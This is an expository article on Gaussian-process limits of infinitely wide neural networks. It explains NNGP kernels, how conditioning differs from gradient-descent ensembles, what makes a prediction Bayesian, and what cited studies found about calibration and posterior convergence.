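# Gaussian-process predictions from infinitely wide neural networks, and when they are Bayesian posteriors

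## Priors, posteriors and predictions for a neural network

A neural network is a function that takes an input $x$, such as the pixels of an image or a row of measurements, and returns an output $f(x,w)$, where $w$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, called weights. The network's units are arranged in layers, and each unit applies a fixed nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. The width of a layer is the number of units in it, and an infinitely wide network is the limit as that number grows without bound. This limit is much easier to analyse than a real network because its predictions follow Gaussian distributions with exact formulas.

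Two procedures lead to a Gaussian of this kind. One is Bayesian inference, which starts from a probability distribution over networks and updates it on data. The other is ordinary training, repeated many times from random starting weights. Training here means gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the weights, each in the direction that most reduces the error on the training data. Both procedures give a central prediction and a spread for every new input. In Bayesian inference, the spread is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data. Whether the spread across trained networks can be interpreted the same way depends on what a Bayesian posterior is.

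### Bayes' rule for weights

Let the dataset $D$ consist of inputs $X=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ and their observed targets $y=(y_1,\dots,y_n)$. A Bayesian analysis needs a prior and a likelihood. The prior $p(w)$ is a probability distribution over the weights, chosen before seeing the targets. For networks, it is usually the distribution from which the initial weights are drawn for training. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (Bahri, Hanin and colleagues, 2023) uses independent Gaussians with mean zero, where the weights leaving a hidden layer have variance inversely proportional to that layer's width. The likelihood $p(y\mid X,w)$ is the probability of the observed targets given the inputs and weights $w$. A common model takes each target to be the network's output plus independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$.

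Bayes' rule combines the two into the weight posterior:

$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(y\mid X,w)\,p(w)}{p(y\mid X)}.$$

The denominator, the marginal likelihood, is the integral of the numerator over all weights. It does not depend on $w$ and is needed here only to make the probabilities add up to one.

Nobody uses a network for its weights, though. The aim is to predict the target $y_*$ at a new input $x_*$, and for that one averages over the weight posterior:

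$$p(y_*\mid x_*,D)=\int p(y_*\mid x_*,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw.$$

This integral is the posterior predictive. It averages the predictions from all settings of the weights, each in proportion to that setting's posterior probability. Non-Bayesian methods typically choose a single setting by some criterion and use it to predict (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006, chapter *Regression*).

Suppose a model has a single weight, $f(x,w)=wx$, with prior $w\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$ and noise variance 1, and the only observation is $y=1$ at $x=1$. The prior mean of $w$ is 0, and the observation alone would give an estimate of 1. The two are equally precise, so the posterior mean is halfway between them, and the posterior is $w\sim\mathcal N(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. At the new input $x_*=2$, the function value $2w$ has posterior mean 1 and variance 2, down from a prior variance of 4. A new noisy measurement there would have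 variance 3, because the measurement noise adds 1 to the variance of the function value.

### Weights, functions and single outputs

The literature switches between three distributions freely enough to cause confusion. These are the distribution over weights, the distribution over functions, and the distribution of the output at one new input. Each determines the next but does not determine the one before it.

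A distribution over a model's weights defines a distribution over functions. Wilson (2026), in *Gaussian Processes*, illustrates this with the random straight line $f(x)=w_0+w_1x$, whose intercept and slope are independent standard Gaussians. Each draw of the two weights gives a line, and the output at any one input $x$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $1+x^2$. The distribution over lines also describes how outputs at different inputs vary together, which is why observing the output at one input is informative about the output at another. The distributions at single inputs do not capture this. Drawing an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $1+x^2$ at every input would give each output the same distribution, but the resulting function would be noise instead of a line.

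Going back from functions to weights fails for another reason: many weight settings give the same function. In the standard example, given by Bahri and colleagues, reordering the units of a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 such orderings. Networks with the ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative numbers by zero, also have a continuous family of equivalent settings, because one can multiply all the weights into a unit by any positive number and divide all the weights out of it by the same number without changing the output.

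So two quite different weight distributions can give the same distribution over functions. For example, the model $f(x)=(w_1+w_2)x/\sqrt2$, with two independent standard Gaussian weights, makes the same predictions as the one-weight model above, before or after any data, because its slope is also a standard Gaussian. No amount of data about $f$ could determine $w_1$ and $w_2$ separately. A statement about the functions a network may have learned is therefore weaker than a statement about its weights, because even a correct distribution over functions doesn't determine which weights produced it.

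For prediction this is a convenience. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, show that one can skip the weight posterior altogether. Substituting Bayes' rule into the predictive integral gives

$$p(y_*\mid x_*,D)=\frac{p(y,y_*\mid X,x_*)}{p(y\mid X)},$$

where the numerator is the joint distribution of the training targets and the new target under the prior. If one knows how the outputs vary together before training, ordinary conditional probability does the rest. Bahri and colleagues note the assumption behind this change of viewpoint, which is that the likelihood depends on the weights only through the network's outputs. Gaussian noise added to the output satisfies it.

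The function-space view is also the only practical one for infinite width. Networks with a thousand and a million units per layer have different weight spaces, so it makes no sense to ask whether their weight distributions converge. Their outputs at a fixed set of inputs can be compared, because they form a list of numbers whose length doesn't depend on width. *Infinite Limits and Overparameterization* (Grosse, 2021) gives this as the reason for working with functions when taking the limit.

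### Gaussian processes

The distributions over functions that arise at infinite width are Gaussian processes (GPs). A GP is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its mean function gives the expected output at each input, and its kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the outputs at $x$ and $x'$. Together they determine the GP completely. The random straight line is a GP with mean zero and kernel $1+xx'$.

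The attraction of GPs is that conditioning them on data takes only linear algebra. Suppose the prior mean is zero and the observations are exact. Write $k(X,X)$ for the $n\times n$ matrix of covariances among the training inputs and $k(x_*,X)$ for the row of covariances between the new input and each training input. Conditional on $f(X)=y$, the function is again a GP, with mean and covariance

$$\mu(x_*)=k(x_*,X)\,k(X,X)^{-1}\,y,$$

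$$\Sigma(x_*,x_*')=k(x_*,x_*')-k(x_*,X)\,k(X,X)^{-1}\,k(X,x_*').$$

If the observations have independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the only change is that $k(X,X)+\sigma^2I$ replaces $k(X,X)$ in both lines, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

In the formula for the mean, $k(x_*,X)$ measures how strongly the new output varies with each training output under the prior. The inverse matrix corrects for overlap among the training points, so that two nearly identical inputs together count for little more than one. Their product is a row of coefficients, and the prediction is the sum of the observed targets weighted by these coefficients. In the formula for the covariance, the first term is the prior uncertainty and the second is the amount the observations remove. The covariance depends on the training inputs but not on the targets $y$, which Rasmussen and Williams note is a property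 of the Gaussian distribution.

Suppose we measure a single value exactly. The textbook chapter *Gaussian Processes* writes $\rho$ for the correlation between the measured value and the value to be predicted, and $z$ for the number of standard deviations between the measurement and its expected value. The measurement moves the prediction by $\rho z$ prior standard deviations and multiplies the standard deviation by $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. For example, suppose the measured value is 2 and the kernel is the common $\exp(-\tfrac12|x-x'|^2)$, which has prior variance 1. At distance 1 the correlation is about 0.61, so the prediction is about 1.2 and the standard deviation falls from 1 to about 0.8. At distance 3 the correlation is about 0.01, so the prediction and standard deviation barely change from their prior values.

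Observation noise adds $\sigma^2$ to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, which makes each measurement less informative. The mean no longer has to pass through the observed targets, and some uncertainty about the function remains even at the training inputs. The one-weight model, whose kernel is $xx'$, provides a check. With noise variance 1, the mean at $x_*=2$ is $2\times\tfrac12\times1=1$ and the variance is $4-2\times\tfrac12\times2=2$, the same values as from the weight posterior.

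### Conditioning a random network, or training many

*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) compares the two procedures for infinitely wide networks.

The first uses the fact that a wide network with random weights is a draw from a GP. That GP's kernel, the NNGP kernel $K$, is the covariance between the random network's outputs at two inputs. Replacing $k$ with $K$ in the conditioning formulas gives the NNGP posterior. This is exact Bayesian inference and involves no training.

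The other procedure, which resembles what practitioners do, is to draw random weights, train the whole network by gradient descent until it fits the data, record its prediction at $x_*$, and repeat with new random weights. The predictions vary because each run starts from different weights. Lee and colleagues show that, at infinite width and with squared-error loss, these predictions also follow a Gaussian, the trained-ensemble distribution. Its formula contains both $K$ and a second kernel, the neural tangent kernel $\Theta$, which governs how gradient descent changes the network's outputs.

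A finite version of this, called a deep ensemble, is widely used. The user trains several copies of one network separately from different random starts and averages their predictions. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2016) proposed these ensembles as a way to estimate predictive uncertainty, compared them with approximate Bayesian methods, and presented them as a non-Bayesian alternative. Each of their networks outputs a whole predictive distribution, whereas each network in the infinite-width analysis outputs a single number, so all the spread in that analysis comes from the random starts.

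Conditioning and gradient descent both begin with the same random functions and, without observation noise, end with functions that fit the same data. Rasmussen and Williams suggest picturing conditioning as drawing functions from the prior and rejecting those that disagree with the observations. This would be far too slow in practice, but it gives the right result. The remaining functions keep the odds they had relative to one another under the prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* identifies this preservation of ratios as the essence of conditionalization, the Bayesian norm for changing one's probabilities in the light of evidence. Gradient descent instead changes every random function, however badly it fits, until it fits the data, so the frequency of a given fitted function depends on how many starting points lead to it. There is no obvious reason why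 these frequencies should match the odds produced by conditioning. Lee and colleagues observe that they do not match when all layers are trained, since the resulting Gaussian is not the posterior of any probabilistic model.

### What makes a prediction Bayesian

That is a strong claim because it covers every possible prior, not just the one with kernel $K$. What would refute it depends on what "Bayesian" means. A predictive rule is any procedure that turns a dataset into a probability distribution for new outputs. It is Bayesian in the strict sense if one prior, fixed in advance, together with a likelihood, yields its predictions for every dataset.

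The words "every dataset" are essential, because any rule would count as Bayesian if we could choose a new prior for each dataset. Suppose that a rule, after seeing one particular dataset, predicts $\mathcal N(3,1)$ for some new output. A prior in which that output is $\mathcal N(3,1)$ and independent of the training data gives the same prediction. But this prior stops matching the rule as soon as the data change and the rule's prediction changes with them.

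A sequence of observations without inputs shows most easily how restrictive the requirement is. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (Fortini and Petrone, 2024) starts from the predictions. Any list of one-step-ahead predictions, one for each possible past, defines a joint distribution for the observations in the order they arrive. The restrictive part is exchangeability, which means that reordering the observations does not change their joint distribution. It holds if and only if each prediction treats the past observations symmetrically and the predicted joint distribution of the next two observations stays the same when they swap places. For an infinite exchangeable sequence, de Finetti's representation theorem then guarantees a unique prior such that the observations behave as if someone had drawn an unknown distribution from the prior and then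 sampled independently from that distribution.

A prediction rule can be Gaussian at every step and treat past observations symmetrically, yet match no prior over an unknown distribution with independent sampling. For example, suppose a rule predicts $\mathcal N(0,1)$ for the first observation and, for each later one, a Gaussian of variance 1 centred on the average of all previous observations. Before any data arrive, this rule implies a variance of 1 for the first observation and 2 for the second. Swapping the two would therefore change their joint distribution, which cannot happen under such a prior.

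In regression, the targets at different inputs need not be interchangeable, but the same consistency requirement applies. Predicting at $x_a$ and then at $x_b$, given the outcome at $x_a$, must imply the same joint distribution as predicting in the opposite order. GP conditioning always meets this requirement because all its predictions come from one joint Gaussian specified before the data are seen.

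A prediction rule can be Bayesian in this strict sense even if its prior is a poor one. Subjective Bayesians, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, permit every coherent prior, so the distribution of a network's starting weights qualifies even if programmers chose it only because it makes training stable. Some statisticians use the word "Bayesian" more liberally. In *Martingale posterior distributions*, Fong and colleagues (2021) specify the one-step-ahead predictions directly, with no likelihood or prior, and require a weaker condition that is enough to make the predictions converge as imagined future data accumulate. A rule may count as Bayesian by that standard without corresponding to any single prior.

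## How random weights produce a Gaussian process and its predictions

Conditioning a random network on data requires only the joint distribution of its outputs before training. This distribution has no convenient formula for a network of ordinary size, but it becomes simple when the network is very wide.

Neal (1994), in *Priors for Infinite Networks*, observed that a prior over connection weights has no direct meaning and matters only through the prior over functions it implies. He showed that, with suitable scaling, this prior over functions has a reasonable limit as the number of hidden units goes to infinity. He concluded that a Bayesian doesn't need to keep a network small to avoid overfitting.

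### One hidden layer

Take a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units and a single output:

$$f(x)=b+\sum_{j=1}^{m}v_j\,h_j(x),\qquad h_j(x)=g(a_j+u_j\cdot x).$$

Here $u_j$ is the vector of weights into unit $j$, $v_j$ is the weight from that unit to the output, and $g$ is the nonlinear function. The biases $a_j$ and $b$ are adjustable constants. The weights and biases are random and independent, with mean zero. $(u_j, a_j, v_j)$ has the same distribution for every unit, and $b$ is Gaussian with variance $\sigma_b^2$.

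For a fixed input $x$, the $m$ terms $v_jh_j(x)$ are independent because no two share a weight. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent terms with the same distribution and finite variance is approximately Gaussian, whatever that distribution is. If the variance of the output weights were fixed, the variance of the sum would grow in proportion to $m$, so Neal gave each $v_j$ variance $\sigma_v^2/m$, which keeps the variance of the output the same at every width.

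For a Gaussian process, the outputs at different inputs must also be jointly Gaussian. For any finite list of inputs, each hidden unit contributes a whole vector of numbers, one per input, and these vectors are independent from unit to unit. The multivariate central limit theorem then makes their sum jointly Gaussian. The mean is zero, and the covariance is

$$K(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_v^2\,\mathbb E\big[h(x)\,h(x')\big],$$

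where $h$ is a single random hidden unit. Cross terms between different units vanish because their output weights are independent with mean zero. Each of the $m$ remaining terms contributes $\sigma_v^2/m$ times the same expectation. This is the NNGP kernel for one hidden layer, and apart from the bias term it measures how similarly a random hidden unit responds to two inputs.

In the limit, the distribution of the output weights affects the process only through its variance. Weights of $\pm\sigma_v/\sqrt m$, with each sign chosen by a coin flip, give the same process as Gaussian weights of the same variance. The full distribution of the input weights matters because it determines the expectation, and the nonlinearity matters too. Neal (2022) contrasted smooth units with step functions in the seminar *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*. With smooth units, the correlation between the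 outputs at two nearby inputs falls off with the square of the distance between them, and the random functions are smooth. With step functions, the correlation falls off with the distance itself, and the functions are as jagged as a Brownian motion path.

Neal showed that a limiting process exists but left its covariance function as an expectation to be evaluated. Williams, in *Computing with Infinite Networks*, evaluated it analytically for certain nonlinearities and weight priors, which made it possible to compute an infinite network's predictions with ordinary matrix operations.

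### An example with ReLU units

The smallest useful example has inputs of length 1, one hidden ReLU layer and no biases. All weights are standard Gaussians, and a factor in front of the sum does the scaling:

$$f(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{m}}\;\sum_{j=1}^{m}v_j\max(0,\,u_j\cdot x).$$

The $1/\sqrt m$ is Neal's scaling, and the 2 makes up for the ReLU setting half of the responses to zero. The kernel is therefore $K(x,x')=2\,\mathbb E[\max(0,u\cdot x)\max(0,u\cdot x')]$, which depends only on the angle $\varphi$ between the two inputs.

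To compute it, note that only the part of $u$ lying in the plane of $x$ and $x'$ affects the two dot products. That part has a random length $r$ with $\mathbb E[r^2]=2$ and a direction $\theta$, measured from $x$, that is uniform around the circle. Both dot products are positive when $\theta$ is within a right angle of both inputs, which leaves an arc of length $\pi-\varphi$. Hence

$$K=\frac{2\cdot 2}{2\pi}\int_{\varphi-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\theta\,\cos(\theta-\varphi)\,d\theta=\frac{\sin\varphi+(\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi}{\pi}.$$

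For identical inputs $K=1$, so every output has prior variance 1. For opposite inputs $K=0$, because no unit is active on both. For perpendicular inputs $K=1/\pi\approx0.318$. This value is positive because some units are active on both inputs and ReLU activations are never negative, whereas a linear network would give 0.

The example also shows how the output becomes Gaussian as the width grows. If the hidden weights $u_j$ are fixed and only the output weights vary, the output is exactly Gaussian at any width, with variance $\frac2m\sum_j\max(0,u_j\cdot x)^2$. Across draws of the hidden weights, this variance has mean 1 and standard deviation $\sqrt{5/m}$. The standard deviation is 0.71 at width 10, so the output follows a mixture of very different Gaussians, but it falls to 0.02 at width 10,000, where the mixture is almost a single Gaussian.

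### Deeper networks

A unit in the second hidden layer receives a weighted sum of the first layer's responses, which is the kind of sum Neal analysed. If that sum is Gaussian with a known covariance, we can apply the nonlinearity, sum again, and find the covariance one layer up. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, used this argument to compute the kernel of a network of any depth. Let the weights leaving a layer have variance $\sigma_w^2$ divided by that layer's width, let the biases have variance $\sigma_b^2$, and let $d$ be the number of input coordinates. Then

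$$K^0(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,\frac{x\cdot x'}{d},\qquad K^{l}(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E\big[g(s)\,g(t)\big],$$

where $s$ and $t$ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, variances $K^{l-1}(x,x)$ and $K^{l-1}(x',x')$, and covariance $K^{l-1}(x,x')$. The index $l$ counts hidden layers, and the NNGP kernel $K$ is the one at the last of them. Each step needs only three numbers from the layer below. For ReLU units the expectation has a closed form, and for other nonlinearities a computer can evaluate the two-dimensional integral numerically.

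The example corresponds to $\sigma_w^2=2$, no biases and a starting kernel of $\cos\varphi$. For perpendicular inputs, the kernel starts at 0 and rises to 0.318 after one hidden layer, 0.494 after two and 0.605 after three. It approaches 1 as depth increases, and in that limit the random function has the same value at every input of length 1. Lee and colleagues describe a related problem for tanh units. In very deep networks, depending on the weight and bias variances, either all inputs look alike or even similar inputs look unrelated. Their predictions were most accurate near the boundary between these two cases, where the kernel keeps information about the inputs through more layers.

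This layer-by-layer argument has a gap because, at any finite width, the sums entering the second layer are only approximately Gaussian, and its units are not independent, since they all take inputs from the same first layer. Lee and colleagues avoided the difficulty by sending the widths to infinity one layer at a time, starting with the first, but real networks have no such order. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the same limit holds when all the hidden layers grow together, even at different rates. Their theorem assumes independent Gaussian weights with the usual scaling and a continuous nonlinearity that satisfies $|g(s)|\le c+k|s|$ for some constants $c$ and $k$. ReLU and sigmoid units satisfy this bound, but an exponential unit does not. A function that grows too fast can turn a Gaussian input into an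 output with infinite variance.

Matthews and colleagues also measured how closely finite-width networks match the limit. They passed ten random inputs through 2,000 random ReLU networks and compared the outputs with 2,000 draws from the corresponding Gaussian process. The discrepancy shrank as the width grew, but at a given width it was larger for deeper networks. The limit also holds for some networks that aren't fully connected. Bahri and colleagues give the corresponding recursion for convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, and report that the limit holds for the attention layers used in language models too.

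The NNGP limit assumes that the dataset stays fixed while the width goes to infinity. Helias and colleagues obtain the NNGP as the limit of the Bayesian posterior when the number of training samples is small. They find that when the number of samples grows in proportion to the width, the kernel adapts to the training targets, unlike the NNGP kernel.

### Weights with infinite variance

The central limit theorem requires finite variance, which some distributions lack. A standard example is the Cauchy distribution, which resembles a Gaussian in the middle but has much heavier tails. The average of any number of independent Cauchy variables has the same distribution as one of them, so averaging never produces a Gaussian. The Cauchy and the Gaussian both belong to the stable distributions, a family with an index $\alpha$ between 0 and 2. The Gaussian has $\alpha=2$, the Cauchy has $\alpha=1$,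 and every member except the Gaussian has infinite variance.

Neal suggested in the 1990s that heavy-tailed output weights would lead to a different limit, and Der and Lee (2005) proved it in *Beyond Gaussian Processes*. If the output weights have a symmetric stable distribution and shrink as $m^{-1/\alpha}$ instead of $m^{-1/2}$, the random functions converge to a stable process. In the Gaussian limit, every output weight goes to zero, so no single hidden unit matters. Neal pointed out in his 2022 seminar that with heavier tails, a few units keep a noticeable influence at any width, so the network can still find hidden features in the data.

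Conditioning a stable process on data is much harder, because the process need not have a covariance function and the formulas for Gaussian processes no longer apply. Neal told the seminar that there was no feasible way to do inference directly with the limiting process. Loría and Bhadra (2023), in *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks*, have since found one for networks with a single hidden layer of step-function units. They introduce random scale factors such that, once these are known, the outputs are Gaussian with a computable kernel. They then average over the scale factors by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws samples from a distribution that has no simple formula. The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of input coordinates, so the method is practical for two or three. In their experiments, it predicted functions with sudden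 jumps better than Gaussian processes did.

### A prior on functions that nobody chose directly

The user of an NNGP chooses a depth, a nonlinearity and the variances of the weights and biases. Those choices alone determine the prior over functions, as Huang and Deng (2026) note in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*. The prior can contain assumptions that the user never considered.

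The ReLU example strongly restricts which functions are possible. Because $\max(0,z)-\max(0,-z)=z$ for any number $z$, the difference $f(x)-f(-x)$ is a linear function of $x$ for every setting of the weights and at every width. The model therefore gives probability zero to any function with a nonlinear part that changes sign when $x$ does, such as a cubic term, and no amount of data can change this. The restriction is not obvious from the choice of standard Gaussian weights. Adding biases to the hidden units removes it.

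The procedure is still Bayesian with such a prior, but only its predictions can tell us how much the hidden assumptions matter.

### Predictions from data

Putting $K$ in place of $k$ in the conditioning formulas gives the NNGP posterior. With a single training input $x_1$, whose target $y_1$ carries no noise, the mean and variance at a new input reduce to

$$\mu(x_*)=\frac{K(x_*,x_1)}{K(x_1,x_1)}\,y_1,\qquad s^2(x_*)=K(x_*,x_*)-\frac{K(x_*,x_1)^2}{K(x_1,x_1)}.$$

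In the ReLU example, suppose the target is 1 and the test input is at a right angle to the training input. Then $K$ is 1 on the diagonal and 0.318 off it. The posterior mean is $0.318\times1=0.318$, and the variance is $1-0.318^2=0.899$, so the observation removes about a tenth of the prior variance. If the test input were at 60 degrees, the off-diagonal entry would be 0.609, the mean 0.609 and the variance 0.629. An input opposite the training point would keep its prior mean of 0 and variance of 1.

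Adding a second hidden layer also changes the prediction at a right angle, giving it a mean of 0.494 and a variance of 0.756. Both predictions are exact posteriors, but the networks have different priors.

Lee and colleagues tested such predictions in 2017 on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), treating the class labels as numerical targets. With 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the best ReLU NNGP classified 55.7% of test images correctly, compared with 53.1% for the best fully connected network trained by gradient descent. With 50,000 MNIST training images, the figures were 98.75% and 98.64%. They also found that errors on test images increased with the predicted variance.

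Whereas these comparisons use trained networks, Matthews and colleagues compared the NNGP posterior with the posterior of a finite Bayesian network. This is closer to what the limit describes, though convergence of the prior does not by itself prove that the exact posterior converges. They used long MCMC runs to sample from the weight posterior of networks with three hidden layers of 50 units. The predictions agreed closely on five of six small datasets. On the sixth, which covered the water resistance of yacht hulls, the finite network assigned higher probability to the held-out measurements. This dataset also had the most input coordinates, so the agreement may not carry over to larger problems. On one dataset of 100 points, MCMC took 44 hours on ten processor cores, while the Gaussian process took seconds.

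### Why classification has no exact formula

The conditioning formulas assume Gaussian noise, which makes the targets and the function values jointly Gaussian. Class labels are discrete, so they don't fit this assumption. The usual model for two classes gives the positive class the probability $1/(1+e^{-f(x)})$, and softmax extends this to several classes by turning a list of outputs into probabilities that add up to one.

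Suppose that the single training point in the ReLU example has the label "positive" instead of the target 1. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of $f(x)$ at that point is proportional to

$$\frac{e^{-f^2/2}}{1+e^{-f}}.$$

This is no longer a Gaussian. With one training point we can compute the integral numerically, and the predicted probability of the positive class is about 0.59 at the training input and 0.53 at the right-angle input. The label is weak evidence because, under the model, labels are noisy. Even where $f(x)=1$, the negative class occurs 27% of the time. With 10,000 training images in ten classes, however, the integral is over 100,000 unknown function values and has no closed form.

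One option is to keep the classification model and approximate its posterior, for instance by MCMC. The other is to treat the labels as numbers, as Lee and colleagues did, and use the exact regression formulas. The result is then a Gaussian over real numbers, most of which are not possible labels, and it does not contain class probabilities. A common rule is to use the probability that a class's output is the largest as the probability of that class. In the example, this corresponds to the probability that $f(x_*)$ is positive, which is 0.63 at a right angle and exactly 1 at the training input. These differ a good deal from 0.53 and 0.59. Adlam, Lee and colleagues tested both approaches in *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors* (2020), and acknowledge that confidences obtained by such a rule are not the Bayesian posterior of any model.

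### How well calibrated the predictions were

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that about 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are right. Adlam and colleagues carried out the first extensive study of calibration in infinitely wide networks. They used three measures, for all of which lower is better. Expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, so it rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Negative log-likelihood penalises a model for giving low probability to the true label.

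The main experiment used a softmax on top of NNGP outputs and sampled from the posterior by MCMC. The training data were CIFAR-10 images, and the baseline was a single finite network of the same architecture, trained in the ordinary way. The test was repeated on images with artificial fog, which neither model had seen in training.

| Test images | Measure | Fully connected network | Fully connected NNGP | Convolutional network | Convolutional NNGP |
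|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Accuracy | 48.7% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |
| Clean | Calibration error | 0.209 | 0.072 | 0.283 | 0.031 |
| Clean | Brier score | 0.711 | 0.629 | 0.685 | 0.519 |
| Heavy fog | Accuracy | 24.1% | 25.1% | 28.7% | 28.9% |
| Heavy fog | Calibration error | 0.279 | 0.057 | 0.420 | 0.134 |
| Heavy fog | Brier score | 0.961 | 0.847 | 1.052 | 0.846 |

The gap in calibration is large. In heavy fog, where accuracy was nearly equal, the trained networks had a worse Brier score than 0.9, the score from assigning each of the ten classes a probability of 10%. Adlam and colleagues concluded that ordinary training is partly responsible for neural networks' overconfidence, because the prior implied by the random initial weights is well calibrated after proper conditioning.

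That is plausible, but the two models differ in width as well as in how they learn from data, and the experiment does not separate these differences. A single trained network also does no averaging, so the comparison does not show how an ensemble would have done. The settings favoured the NNGP too, because Adlam and colleagues tuned the weight variances for it and then used the same values for the network. When they tuned the network separately, its accuracy improved, though the calibration results were broadly similar.

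The regression results are less favourable. The NNGP had the lowest average error, or tied for it, on five of eight standard datasets, but it had the best negative log-likelihood on only two. The fairest comparison for the kernel itself is with a Gaussian process that uses a standard squared-exponential kernel, which is unrelated to neural networks. On negative log-likelihood, each did better on four datasets. Good uncertainty estimates on these datasets therefore seem to come more from exact Bayesian inference than from the network's prior.

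Adlam and colleagues also applied the regression shortcut to CIFAR-10 images with many kinds of corruption. At severe levels, the convolutional NNGP had better Brier scores and calibration errors than every method in an earlier benchmark, including deep ensembles, though they noted that stronger baselines had since appeared. Its accuracy was well below that of the best networks, so they tried to close the gap by feeding the features of a large pre-trained network into an NNGP. Across all corruptions, this hybrid had a median calibration error of 0.025, against 0.154 for an ensemble of small networks trained on the same features. Combining ensembling with two other corrections gave an error of 0.028 and a slightly better median Brier score than the hybrid. The hybrid is no longer a fully Bayesian treatment of the network, because ordinary training produced the features.

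Lee and colleagues suggested in 2017 that NNGP variances could help in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which data points to label. *A Framework and Benchmark for Deep Batch Active Learning for Regression* (2022) compares many kernels for this purpose, and the NNGP kernel performed badly. The networks in that benchmark are finite and learn features from the data, so a kernel that does not depend on the targets may be a poor guide to which new labels would improve them most.

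## What the Gaussian-process posterior says about the weights

Matthews and colleagues found that finite Bayesian networks and the NNGP posterior made similar predictions on most of their small datasets. Agreement in a few cases doesn't prove that the exact posterior of a finite network converges to the NNGP posterior as its width grows. If it doesn't converge, the NNGP is only a GP model whose kernel comes from a network.

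### The posterior converges along with the prior

Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, proved that the exact posterior converges as the width goes to infinity with the dataset fixed. They assume that the likelihood depends on the weights only through the network's outputs at the training inputs, and that it is a continuous, bounded function of those outputs, the same at every width. Gaussian noise with positive variance and a softmax over classes both meet these conditions.

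The proof takes only a few lines. Write $\ell(f)$ for the likelihood of the observed targets when the network computes the function $f$. By Bayes' rule, the posterior average of any quantity $h(f)$ is a ratio of two averages over the prior:

$$\mathbb E[h(f)\mid D]=\frac{\mathbb E[h(f)\,\ell(f)]}{\mathbb E[\ell(f)]}.$$

If $h$ is continuous and bounded, then so is $h\ell$. Convergence in distribution means the averages of all such functions converge. So if the random network converges to a GP, the numerator and denominator converge to their values under that GP. If the denominator's limit is not zero, the ratio converges to the GP's posterior average. This argument doesn't require the posterior to be Gaussian. With a softmax likelihood, the limit is the non-Gaussian posterior that Adlam and colleagues sampled by MCMC.

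The mean and variance of a prediction are averages of unbounded quantities, so the theorem applies to them only if the corresponding averages also converge under the prior. Earlier results on wide networks establish this for the usual architectures. The theorem does not cover noise-free observations because their likelihood is not a bounded function. The noise-free formulas result from taking the width to infinity first and then the noise variance to zero.

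Hron and colleagues also checked the result numerically on a small dataset. They used rejection sampling, which follows Rasmussen and Williams's picture of conditioning and avoids any doubt about whether an MCMC run has converged. They drew all the weights from the prior and kept each draw with probability $\exp\!\big(-\sum_i(y_i-f(x_i))^2/2\sigma^2\big)$, so the kept draws were exact samples from the weight posterior. The networks had three hidden layers and one input coordinate, and the noise variance was 0.01. Out of two million draws at each width, they kept 3,187 at width 1, 6,796 at width 10, 8,348 at width 100 and 8,596 at width 1,000. The fraction kept estimates the denominator $\mathbb E[\ell(f)]$, which had nearly settled by width 100. At width 1,000, the predictive mean and variance were indistinguishable from those of the NNGP posterior and clearly different from those of the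 trained-ensemble distribution.

The NNGP posterior is therefore the infinite-width limit of Bayesian inference over weights. But the theorem concerns only the functions that the weights produce, and individual weights do not appear in the limiting formulas.

### Individual weights hardly move

Hron and colleagues proved that, as the width grows, the posterior of any finite set of weights converges to the prior, except for the bias added directly to the output. If we fix a few of the other weights at arbitrary values, the rest of a very wide network still produces the same GP. The probability of the data therefore doesn't depend on those values, so conditioning on the data leaves their distribution unchanged.

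This seems to conflict with the fact that the posterior fits the data. The one-hidden-layer ReLU network from the previous section, $f(x)=\sqrt{2/m}\sum_j v_j\max(0,u_j\cdot x)$, shows how both can be true. Suppose the only observation is $y_1=1$ at an input $x_1$ of length 1, with noise variance 0.1, and the width $m$ is 10,000. If we hold the hidden weights $u_j$ fixed, the posterior mean of an output weight is

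$$\mathbb E[v_j\mid u,D]\approx\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{m}}\;\frac{\max(0,u_j\cdot x_1)}{1+0.1}.$$

For a unit with $u_j\cdot x_1=1$, the shift is about 0.013, compared with a prior standard deviation of 1. Nobody could detect such a small shift in a single weight. But every active unit's weight shifts in the direction that raises the output at $x_1$, and together these shifts raise the mean output there from 0 to 0.91.

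The uncertainty falls in a similar way. Each output weight keeps almost all its prior variance, but the weights of any two active units become very slightly negatively correlated, so if one is high, the others tend to be slightly lower. Across millions of pairs, these correlations reduce the variance of the output at $x_1$ from 1 to 0.09. Without them, the variance would stay at almost exactly 1.

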